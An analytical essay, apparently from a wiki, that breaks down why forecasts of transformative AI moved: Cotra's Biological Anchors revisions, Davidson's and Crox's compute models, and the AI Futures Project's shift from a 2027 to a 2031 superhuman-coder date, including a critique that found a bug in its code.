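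The formula helps to separate drift from a change of view. Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of a dramatic change by the end of 2026. If that change doesn't happen and he learns nothing else, his median moves to what was the 54.5th percentile. If he gave each year around the median about a 10% chance, that is a delay of about five months. The effect between April 2025 and January 2026 was probably smaller, because he is unlikely to have given AGI more than a few percent chance of arriving in those nine months. Drift might explain a month or two of the two-and-a-half-year shift in his median.

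## Why the Biological Anchors median of about 2050 came to look too late

Almost everyone who has revised Biological Anchors has moved its median earlier, whereas drift would move it later. Cotra went from about 2050 to about 2040 in 2022. Davidson's model gave 2043 the following year, and in 2025 John Crox put newer numbers into that model and got about 2030. In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s and said the 2050s were no longer plausible. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can be certain that 2050 was wrong. But some of the inputs behind it now look far off, and people disagree about which ones mattered.

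### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her model had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050 in 2020. The 2022 figures were her personal view, but that view had been close to the model's results in 2020, so the comparison is fair.

Cotra's new median of 2040 depends on a sharp drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after that date. Readers pointed out that her figures implied a 3.75% chance per year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% per year through the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training couldn't keep growing at boom rates, so the yearly chance should fall once growth slowed. One reader agreed but thought she would have to be very sure that the slowdown would start right around 2040. If she had spread the 25 percentage points between 2036 and 2050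 evenly, her median would have been 2044. Four of the ten years by which her median moved therefore depend on the drop after 2040. She did warn that her numbers were volatile.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance but didn't say how many years each was worth:

| Reason, in Cotra's order | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for transformative AI | AI only has to automate most machine-learning research, not almost all remote work | Milestone |
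| Shorter training horizons | The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Parameter |
| A language-model anchor | Separate weight on scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain | Debatable |
| Research and spending that respond to AI progress | Growth depends on investment and on AI's own help with research | Structure |
| Continued success of deep learning | Slightly more confidence that scaling up 2020 methods would work | Evidence, acting on a parameter |
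| Surprising benchmark results | AI beat forecasters' expectations on several tests | Evidence |
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | Nearly ten times the original estimate | Parameter |

The second reason is that Cotra lowered H, the effective horizon length in her formula. She had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills from little experience, as people do. Training for that ability could require many complete episodes of learning something hard, each counting as a single data point, which pushed her median for H up to several hours. By 2022 she thought the first transformative models could do without such training, because a model that writes code much like the code it was trained on might be enough to speed up AI research. She had seen little evidence that the training itself was coming to need less compute. Since H multiplies the whole requirement, cutting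 it from five hours to three minutes removes two orders of magnitude, which moves the date 3.6 years earlier in the toy model at 3.6-fold growth.

Adding the language-model anchor is closer to a parameter change than a structural one, even though it adds a new hypothesis to the list. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its H is about one second, and the short-horizon hypothesis already included values that low. Shifting the old model's weight towards the bottom of the short-horizon range would have nearly the same effect.

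Surprising benchmark results are a reason to change a forecast, but Cotra's model had no input for them. It used brains, rather than the abilities of current AI, to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. She adjusted her forecast by judgment and was unsure whether she had adjusted it enough.

The correction to computation per dollar is the only item on Cotra's list whose effect an outsider can estimate with much confidence. It shifts the date by a little under two years in the toy model, and she listed it last. She also saw a few reasons to expect a later date, such as the Chinchilla result and her surprise that companies weren't making more commercial use of language models, but she thought these were much weaker.

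Cotra attributed her revision from 2050 to 2040 mostly to further thinking and conversations, and much less to events. The size of the revision therefore doesn't measure how far AI progress exceeded expectations between 2020 and 2022.

### A lower bar that depends on feedback

Cotra's first reason is hard to separate from the others. In 2020 she pictured AI automating science in general, which would be like adding a huge number of scientists and would set off explosive technological progress. By 2022 she thought automating AI research would have almost the same effect, because those automated researchers would soon build AI that could automate the rest of science.

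In her simplified example, once AI can do AI research, human developers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If AI systems do that research ten times faster, it would take one year.

With these numbers, the new forecast for the lower bar is ten years earlier than the old forecast for the higher one. If the forecaster adds feedback first, it accounts for nine of those years, because it moves the AI scientist from ten years after automated AI research to one year after. Lowering the bar then accounts for the remaining year. But if the forecaster lowers the bar first, that change accounts for all ten years and feedback for none.

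The second way of dividing the credit doesn't make much sense here, because Cotra changed her milestone as a result of changing her view of the mechanism. Without feedback, automating AI research would just mean automating one more field, and she would have had no reason to call it transformative.

The lower bar also reduces both the required model size and H. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI research was especially easy to learn with short-horizon training. The redefinition therefore contributes to the second reason on her list as well as the first.

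One reader objected that AI research might be limited by computation rather than human labour. Developers had set recent records on two prominent benchmarks by combining fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation, and automating their work wouldn't make the computers any faster. This is a strong objection to Cotra's example of a tenfold speedup. If automated researchers only doubled the pace, the AI scientist would arrive five years after automated AI research, and her new milestone would just be easier to reach than the old one.

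Davidson's model came out after Cotra revised her estimate, but Alexander wrote in 2023 that she had moved to 2040 partly because Davidson's work convinced her, in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*. Her 2040 and his 2043 therefore aren't independent estimates.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox's revision is easier to take apart because he reported what each change did separately. He kept Davidson's equations and milestone, raised the growth of effective compute to match newer data from Epoch AI, and lowered the compute requirement:

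| Compute requirement | Davidson's growth, about 2.5-fold a year | Newer growth, about 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| About 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Together they bring it forward by about eleven years rather than thirteen, because their effects overlap, as in the toy model. Crox credited growth with about half of the total, which is right if faster growth is applied first. If the lower requirement is applied first, growth adds only about three years, less than a third of the total.

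Crox got the faster growth mostly by changing how quickly inputs expand. He raised the annual growth in the share of AI computing power used for training from Davidson's 55% to 150%. He left the returns to software research at 1.25 and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year. Together, these settings make algorithms about three times as efficient each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3), which matches the rate Epoch AI had found.

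Twelvefold growth doesn't last in this model, however. In the right-hand column, lowering the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude saves six years, which is how long that much growth takes at about fourfold a year. A likely reason is that Davidson capped the share of computing power used for training at 10%. Once developers reach the cap, training runs can grow only as fast as the supply and efficiency of the world's chips, and faster early growth means developers reach the cap sooner.

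Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He first estimated the effective compute of leading models in late 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which he converted to about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP to account for better algorithms since 2022. For OpenAI's o1, he used the price of access as a rough guide to its size and got about 10^27.

He then guessed that such models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If 10^27 FLOP is enough to automate 2.5% of tasks, full automation takes about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a little over five orders of magnitude more.

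The 2.5% has little direct support, because none of the evidence Crox cited measures the share of research tasks that AI could take over. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and acknowledged that the estimate was hard to ground in data. He cited a METR benchmark on which leading models scored about as well as human researchers given four hours, and interviews in which AI researchers told Epoch AI that they expected software engineering to drive early automation. He also checked whether researchers would pay about $500 a month for AI tools, roughly the value of automating 1% of a $500,000 job.

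Still, the date doesn't depend much on where the share falls within his range. By Davidson's spacing, going from 1% to 10% requires growth of about one and a half orders of magnitude, which takes less than a year and a half at twelvefold growth per year.

The weaker part of the inference is the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation, which Crox took from Davidson. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson's range, the same 2.5% estimate puts full automation slightly above 10^36 FLOP, where Davidson originally had it. So evidence that AI can do some research tasks shows only that either the requirement was too high or the gap is larger than Davidson guessed.

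Crox's headline date of about 2030 is roughly the average of three scenarios that he worked out in spreadsheets, and it doesn't appear in the grid. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. The conservative scenario widens the gap between 1% and 100% automation to eight orders of magnitude and slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

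### How much of the error was algorithmic progress?

Alexander's explanation is simpler than Crox's. He argues that Cotra got the structure of the problem mostly right but made one large mistake, underestimating the pace of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson estimated it at about 30% a year, while the estimate from newer data is 200%. He says that correcting this alone would have brought her forecast very close to present ones.

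His growth figures differ from Crox's, although both writers drew on Epoch AI. The table's two approximate compute figures for the old forecasts are total growth divided by algorithmic growth.

| Growth per year | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts, by Alexander's figures | About 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Newer data, by Alexander's figures | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold |
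| Davidson's original settings, by Crox's figures | About 2-fold | About 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Newer data, by Crox's figures | 4- to 5-fold | 3-fold | About 12-fold |

(The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, once for the old growth in effective compute and once for the new growth in training compute alone.)

The two newer totals produce nearly the same forecast. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the toy model gives 2031.7 with one and 2031.1 with the other. The old totals differ much more, mostly in training compute, and give 2041.6 and 2050.2. The training compute figures probably differ because Alexander's includes the burst of spending Cotra expected before 2025, while Crox's describes Davidson's model before investors recognize AI's value.

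As a result, the same newer data look like a ten-year correction from Alexander's starting point and a nineteen-year correction from Crox's. Crox also described progress as five times faster than Davidson had assumed, comparing growth of 12 times a year with 2.5 times a year. In orders of magnitude a year, growth is about 2.7 times faster, so the wait is a little over a third as long, rather than a fifth.

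Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was the main source of the growth error. By his figures, it accounts for about three quarters of the increase in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year. Correcting only algorithmic progress moves the toy model's date from 2041.6 to 2033.1, and correcting training compute as well moves it to 2031.7.

Cotra's actual model would not have responded like that, because she also limited how far algorithms could improve. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, the required computation halved every two years but could fall by at most a factor of 1,000 from its 2020 level. That is about ten halvings, so algorithms would reach the limit around 2040. If they improved threefold a year instead, they would reach it in 2026, but the requirement from 2040 onwards would be the same.

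The same goes for nearly all her other hypotheses by about 2050. Faster algorithmic progress would raise the chance of an early arrival, but if the limits stayed where they were, it would hardly change the chance of arrival by 2050. That chance was just under 50%, so the median would barely move. (It would move somewhat more if progress slowed gradually as it neared the limit.) To get the result Alexander describes, Cotra would have needed to raise the limits as well as the rate.

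Crox's grid is also a problem for Alexander's account, which attributes Crox's 2030 to the newer growth numbers and doesn't mention the lower requirement. With the new growth numbers for both compute and algorithms but the old requirement, Davidson's model gives late 2034, even with feedback that Cotra's model lacked. The lower requirement accounts for the remaining shift to 2030, and it has much weaker support than the growth figures.

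#### Where the 30% came from

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained well-known image classifiers and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

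That is an improvement of almost 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they could for a narrow, well-defined test, and because it might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

Alexander thinks the study itself misled Cotra. Later research found that the measured pace of progress depends greatly on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, while researchers had more room for improvement at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's caution explains about a third of the gap between 30% and 200% a year, and the difference between the AlexNet result and the newer estimate explains the rest. Using the AlexNet rate unchanged would have moved the toy model's date by less than four years.

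Epoch AI based the 200% figure on few data points, combined results from different tests, and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Some critics argue that its method overestimates algorithmic progress. Crox's conservative scenario allows for this by assuming improvement of only 50% a year.

Readers raised the issue under Cotra's 2022 update. One asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when Hernandez and Brown had estimated 16 months and newer data suggested about one year. She took ten years off her median but did not list a faster underlying rate among her reasons, so she had not corrected the number that Alexander blames most.

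### Yudkowsky's objection to the structure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thought better numbers couldn't fix the method. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* started a long debate, which Alexander reviewed in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050 but gave few dates of his own. The closest he came was an even-odds bet on 2030, which Alexander describes as not entirely serious.

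Alexander found two of his arguments most persuasive, according to a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*. One is that the computation used by brains or evolution is weak evidence of how much an artificial system needs, because engineers may build intelligence in a completely different way. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm shifts, which a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency can't represent.

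Yudkowsky illustrated the second argument by applying the model to the past. If algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since some date before deep learning, then the methods of that time, given fifty times as much computation, should be able to reproduce anything deep learning could do in 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because the older methods would have failed even with far more computation.

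This is an objection to the equation E = C × A, in which better algorithms multiply the effect of computation. If a new method does things the old one couldn't do at any scale, no value of A describes the improvement. The equation also fits some less extreme cases poorly. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, outperform older designs at large scale but do worse at small scale, so the size of the gain depends on how much computation the developer has. Crox listed this among his caveats and suggested the true relationship might look more like C raised to the power A.

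Alexander replies that, as of early 2026, the paradigm shift hadn't happened. Performance had mostly kept following scaling laws, and he counts only two real breaks in the trends. The first was a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about. The second came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering, and time horizons started growing faster. He considers the second break relevant but too small to be the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

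Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with getting the direction right. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. AI would therefore arrive earlier than Cotra expected, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it. Alexander thinks the first turned out to be true.

This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion more than his objection to the model. His argument allowed for two routes to an early date, and the fact that one came true is little evidence for the other, a paradigm shift. But the smooth trend doesn't completely refute him, because a threefold improvement every year may include several inventions that a forecaster in 2020 couldn't have foreseen, which look like a steady rate when averaged. One reader who rejected Yudkowsky's claims about biology still agreed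 that Cotra had put too much weight on scaling up existing methods and too little on finding methods that scale better.

### Feedback compared with new numbers

In his retrospective, Alexander also writes that adding feedback moved the date from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson also changed the milestone, as he acknowledged in his report for Open Philanthropy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

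Comparing this with the effect of new numbers requires a forecast that combines the new numbers with the old structure. Crox gives one in a note to his central scenario. Using spreadsheets that left out AI's help with research, he projected that models in 2029 would have about 5 × 10^31 FLOP of effective compute. He considered that enough to automate nearly the whole economy. Reaching his full requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP would take most of another year at the slower growth he assumed by then.

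| | Old numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No research feedback | About 2050 | About 2030 |
| Research feedback | 2040 to 2044 | Late 2028 |

The two dates in the table for a model with feedback and the old numbers are Davidson's best-guess results with and without the option of giving a trained AI more time to think. The table's comparison is only approximate, because "about 2050" is a date for Cotra's milestone and because growth can slow more in the spreadsheets than it might in Davidson's model.

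Even so, the new numbers clearly matter more than feedback. They bring the date forward by about twenty years without feedback, and by eleven to fifteen years with it. Davidson estimated that feedback brought the date forward by about six years with the old numbers, while Crox estimated only one or two years with the new ones. As in the toy model, when growth is faster, there is less time for feedback to save.

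In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn had already tried new numbers in Cotra's model. His best guess moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036, and his aggressive version moved it to about 2032. He assumed much slower algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but he also cut the computation a model is assumed to need relative to a brain, by one and a half orders of magnitude in the best guess and two in the aggressive version.

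His result is an imperfect test of the old structure, because his faster rate of algorithmic progress may partly stand in for AI's contribution to AI research, which he complained that Cotra had ignored. He also assumed slower hardware progress than Cotra did, and this was his only disagreement with her that made the date later. In 2023 he withdrew that assumption because he had overlooked chips' gains from less precise arithmetic and circuits built for AI. By then he thought even his aggressive forecast was too cautious.

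Kokotajlo recalled online that he had once changed each number he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked what use the model was if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people chose a date first and then looked for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

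Another critic, commenting on Alexander's retrospective, similarly suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable in 2020. Alexander doubted this, because she had taken the rate from the only suitable study available and had little freedom to choose another. The critic replied that she could have defended many other adjustments, as her 2022 revision showed. Neither side can settle the matter from the published numbers. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had an incentive to revise too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier report look less reasonable. She also described a pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends already believed in short timelines.

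## The five-year shift between the AI 2027 model and its successor

While new growth figures moved forecasts in the Biological Anchors line earlier, the AI Futures Project moved its own model's forecast later. With every input at its median, its April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and its December 2025 model put it in December 2031. Both dates are for the same milestone, so a changed definition doesn't explain any of the five-year shift.

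### How the April 2025 model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described two models of when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler one, time horizon extension, starts from METR's measurement that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

The forecaster then estimates what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He set it high because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, and because the people METR timed to set the scale were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

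At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. The median doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about 7 months and a faster recent trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last), and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% more time. The 16.3 doublings take 73 months with exponential growth and 37 months with superexponential growth.

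The model adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder. It subtracts about one month because companies' internal AI systems are ahead of their public ones.

The last step accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The model treats the months estimated in the earlier steps as months of progress at 2024's pace, with half of that progress coming from algorithms and half from compute. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's forecast, the multiplier on that half rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Overall progress is then 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

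This roughly halves the calendar time needed. In a hand calculation with Lifland's medians, the superexponential case needs 41 months of progress, which take about 21 calendar months. The resulting date is within a month or two of the published one, January 2027. The exponential case needs 77 months of progress, which take about 40 calendar months, giving a date close to the published September 2028. When Lifland drew all the inputs from their ranges, the median was August 2027.

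The second model, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds estimated time for the abilities such an AI would still lack, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median under this model was December 2028. He trusted it more than the simpler model, but the group later used the simpler one to explain its five-year shift.

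### The May 2025 corrections

Lifland revised both models within about a month, after suggestions from an outside reader, Peter Johnson. He estimated how much each change moved the median:

| Change | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the time horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
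| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast for growth in the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast for growth in compute | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings speed up | 1 month later | 1 month later |
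| Whole update | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The separate effects add up to 21 months in the first column and 13 in the second. Lifland attributed the mismatch to random variation between simulations, though overlaps between the changes probably contributed.

The largest change corrected an assumption he hadn't noticed making. In the April model, AI that doubled the speed of software research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. The revised model first calculates how much research people and AI do together, then assumes that each doubling of total research to date brings the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's model.

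The median for time horizon extension was now February 2029. The five-year shift is measured from the April model, so it includes a part that Lifland had already accepted seven months before the new model came out.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the April model after reading its code. The most consequential finding was that the model, when run backwards to 2022, had AI multiplying the speed of algorithmic research by about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024.

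The cause was a bug. Let x be the fraction of the way to the superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and let m₀ and m₁ be the research multipliers at the start and end. Lifland had meant to use the first of these formulas, but the code used the second:

$$m(x) = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_1 - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{x} \qquad\qquad m(x) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

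With m₀ = 1.1 and m₁ = 8.5, the intended formula and the code both give the right values at the two ends, but halfway between them the formula gives 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. The bug therefore exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before it could do all the coding. The AI Futures Project conceded the mistake in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and estimated that fixing it would have moved the median nine months later.

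Most of the other arguments were about the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal thought it absurd to forecast that an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would reach infinity as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The required horizon also has little effect. Jurkovic's was about 80 times shorter than Lifland's, but before counting any help from AI, the difference saves less than eight months on this curve, compared with 28 months on the exponential one.

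The group replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. In its view, the ease of a doubling depends on what AI can already do, so a much less capable AI would have a much longer doubling time. This answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that each doubling is 10% easier than the last, and nearly the whole result depends on that 10% figure.

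titotal also objected to giving the curve 45% of the probability with so little support. One of the original arguments even pointed the wrong way. The forecast had cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a reason to expect acceleration, but a shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than the underlying progress. The group withdrew that argument. It then said that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, for two reasons:

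- An AI that can do everything human experts can, at any length of task, has an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build it, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.
- Very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to another better than specialised knowledge does.

The first argument is good evidence that the trend will bend eventually, provided that such an AI is possible. But the group acknowledged that the bend could come late, and a forecast for the next few years depends on when it starts. Lifland tried to estimate the strength of the bend from his own experience of coding projects, without checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours-long tasks with weeks-long ones suggested that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much effective compute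 as the one before, while comparing weeks-long tasks with years-long ones suggested 0.7. The new model uses a median of 0.92 throughout, so its curve has somewhat the wrong shape by his own intuitions.

Past data can't settle which curve to use. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The group agreed with this part of the critique.

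Another complaint was that the curve in a widely shared graph of time horizons hadn't come from the model. The group apologised for that, and for a separate bug it had since found in the curve, but thought titotal exaggerated the graph's importance. It also rejected the broader conclusion that the model was too poorly supported for people to use in major decisions. It argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a fair argument for building models, but it gives less support to this one, since a simpler model would also improve on intuition alone.

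The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The fixes the two had prompted, along with a few of the group's own, moved the old model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had first replied online that the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

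### The December 2025 model

The new AI Futures Model still uses METR's time horizon, but only to set the compute requirement for the Automated Coder. Lifland now set the required horizon at about 130 years of work, while Kokotajlo set it at three. One reader thought even three years was far more than necessary, and Kokotajlo agreed that this was true of 125 years.

From there the model follows the research process. A reader who had discussed it with its builders summarised the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The main ones are

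$$X = \left(\alpha\, \hat{C}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{L}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\; T X, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}}\, S$$

X is the rate at which a company runs experiments. It depends on experiment compute Ĉ and coding labour L̂, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and α sets their relative weight. As in Davidson's model, a negative ρ means a shortage of either one holds research back. T is research taste, S is software efficiency, and β controls how much harder S becomes to improve. Effective compute E then determines the share of coding that AI can do next.

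The April model converted progress directly into a research multiplier. In the new model, partial automation has to pass through several bottlenecks before it speeds anything up. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The builders set that curve to reach 100% at the Automated Coder and to match their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

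If AI can do half the coding tasks in unlimited quantity, total coding labour in the new model rises at most 2.8-fold with the default settings, because the other half becomes the bottleneck. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of that increase, which leaves a factor of 1.7. Experiment compute limits the gain further. In the April code, the research multiplier was 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder. The two halfway points aren't the same, since the new model's is half the tasks and the April code's is half the progress, but they show why early automation is worth less in the new model.

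A more detailed model also needs more guesses. One input is how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and the same experiment compute, and its 90% range is 2 to about 200. The model also assumes that companies divide their compute between training, experiments and running AI coders in fixed proportions, and its builders said they hadn't had time to work out the best division.

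### The group's account of the five years

The AI Futures Project broke down the move from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's parameters:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and the research workforce | About 1 year later |
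| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | About 1 year later |

Observation accounted for 0.6 of the first year, because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. The group noted that this leaves out time horizons at 50% success, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

The two years of the shift attributed to AI's help with research have two causes. The first is the omission of diminishing returns, which Lifland had already corrected in May. The second is a lower estimate of how much partly capable AI speeds up research. The bug accounts for about half of the second cause's effect.

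The group didn't say how much of the two years each cause accounts for, but other figures suggest a roughly even split. In the hand calculation for the superexponential case, fixing the bug delays the date by about five months. (In the exponential case it delays the date by about ten months, which is how the median of the whole simulation could move by nine.) If the bug fix accounts for half of the second cause's effect, the full effect is about ten months. That leaves about 14 months for diminishing returns, close to the 13 that Lifland measured in May.

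The size of the shift also depends on the starting point. Measured from the old model's exponential case, which gave September 2028, the shift is only three and a quarter years. The group preferred the superexponential case because the new model's median parameters also imply superexponential growth. That is reasonable for comparing mechanisms, but it leaves out a change in the other direction. The old model gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, which the group now thinks was too low. Raising it would have made the old model's median earlier.

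### The order of the changes

The announcement gives one figure for each change but not the order in which the group made them. Some of the figures would probably have been quite different if the group had made the changes in another order.

For example, Lifland's doubling time in the new model was 5.5 months instead of 4.5, and each doubling was 8% easier than the last instead of 10%. Put into the old superexponential curve, these two estimates add 14 months of progress at the 2024 pace. In the April model, which exaggerates the help from AI, that progress takes about 7 months. It takes about 9 months with the bug fixed, and all 14 with no help from AI. The same new estimates therefore delay the forecast by up to twice as much if the group entered them after reducing the help from AI.

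The estimate for slower input growth is probably even more sensitive. In May, new forecasts for compute and workforce growth didn't move the median of the time horizon extension model, but together they delayed the other model's median by about six months. This is probably because growth slows mainly towards the end of the decade, which barely affects a forecast of 2027. In December, the same kind of change added about a year. The December projections may have been more pessimistic, but a slowdown in 2029 can delay a milestone only if other changes have already pushed it that late.

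The effect of a given slowdown in compute growth is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models time horizon growth as proportional to compute growth, because algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Slower compute growth would therefore reduce time horizon growth more than in a model where software research can continue at full speed regardless of compute growth.

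### Numbers, structure and errors

The new parameter estimates clearly count as parameter changes, and experiment compute as a structural change, because the April model's account of software progress did not include it as an input. The other two components are harder to classify.

It seems odd to count a bug fix as a new theory when nobody had changed their mind about how AI research works, although the fix is structural by a strict test because it changes the formula that the computer runs. Leaving out diminishing returns was also a mistake in one sense, because the group hadn't realised what it was assuming. But adding them took a new equation, and a modeller could have left them out deliberately, as Cotra did.

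The successor's projections for compute and labour look like changed numbers, but they could also count as a change to the model's structure. They project each input separately, whereas the April forecast made only rough allowances for slower growth, such as halving compute growth from 2029 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

The totals below assume that the two causes of AI's smaller contribution are worth a year each:

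| Way of sorting | Numbers | Structure | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed formula counts as structure | 2 years | 3 years | – |
| The bug counts as an error | 2 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| The bug and the missing diminishing returns count as errors | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| The same, with compute and labour projections as structure | 1 year | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

Changes to the model's structure account for 1.5 to 3 of the five years, depending on the row, and in the third row changed numbers are the largest category. The group rounded most of its components to whole years, so differences of half a year mean little. A more stable result is that at least two of the five years came from changing how the model represents research, whether one calls the old version simplified or wrong.

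### Did modelling matter more than evidence?

The group claims that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. That claim doesn't determine how to sort the components, because a new number or a new equation can come from either measurement or rethinking.

On a strict count, the breakdown easily supports the claim. Only the 0.6 years from slower time horizons is explicitly evidence, which leaves 4.4 years for everything else. A more generous count would treat all the new parameter estimates and input projections as responses to evidence, giving two years for evidence and three for everything else. The two would tie only if the half-year from choosing a less optimistic formula for early AI help also counted as a response to evidence. That isn't absurd, since METR had found in 2025 that programmers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but the group presents that change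 as a modelling choice.

However, "better modelling" includes a lot of repair work. Fixing and improving the old model had already moved its median 27 months later, to November 2029. The new model's median is about five years later than the original median, so a little under half of the shift didn't require a new model.

The claim also covers forecasters' own views, which moved less than the model did. Lifland's AGI median went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The AI Futures Project attributes this to corrections to the model and to "downlift", which most likely refers to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. His median then moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Overall, modelling changes influenced him more than downlift did.

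The case is weaker for Kokotajlo. By August 2025, four months before the new model came out, his median had already moved from 2028 to the end of 2029, more than half of its total change. At the time he recommended Ryan Greenblatt's reasoning, which was mostly about how AI had progressed that year. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. He had also planned to study Lifland's corrected model, so some of the earlier move may have come from modelling. In December he deferred to the new model over his intuitions, but by then his median had little further to move.

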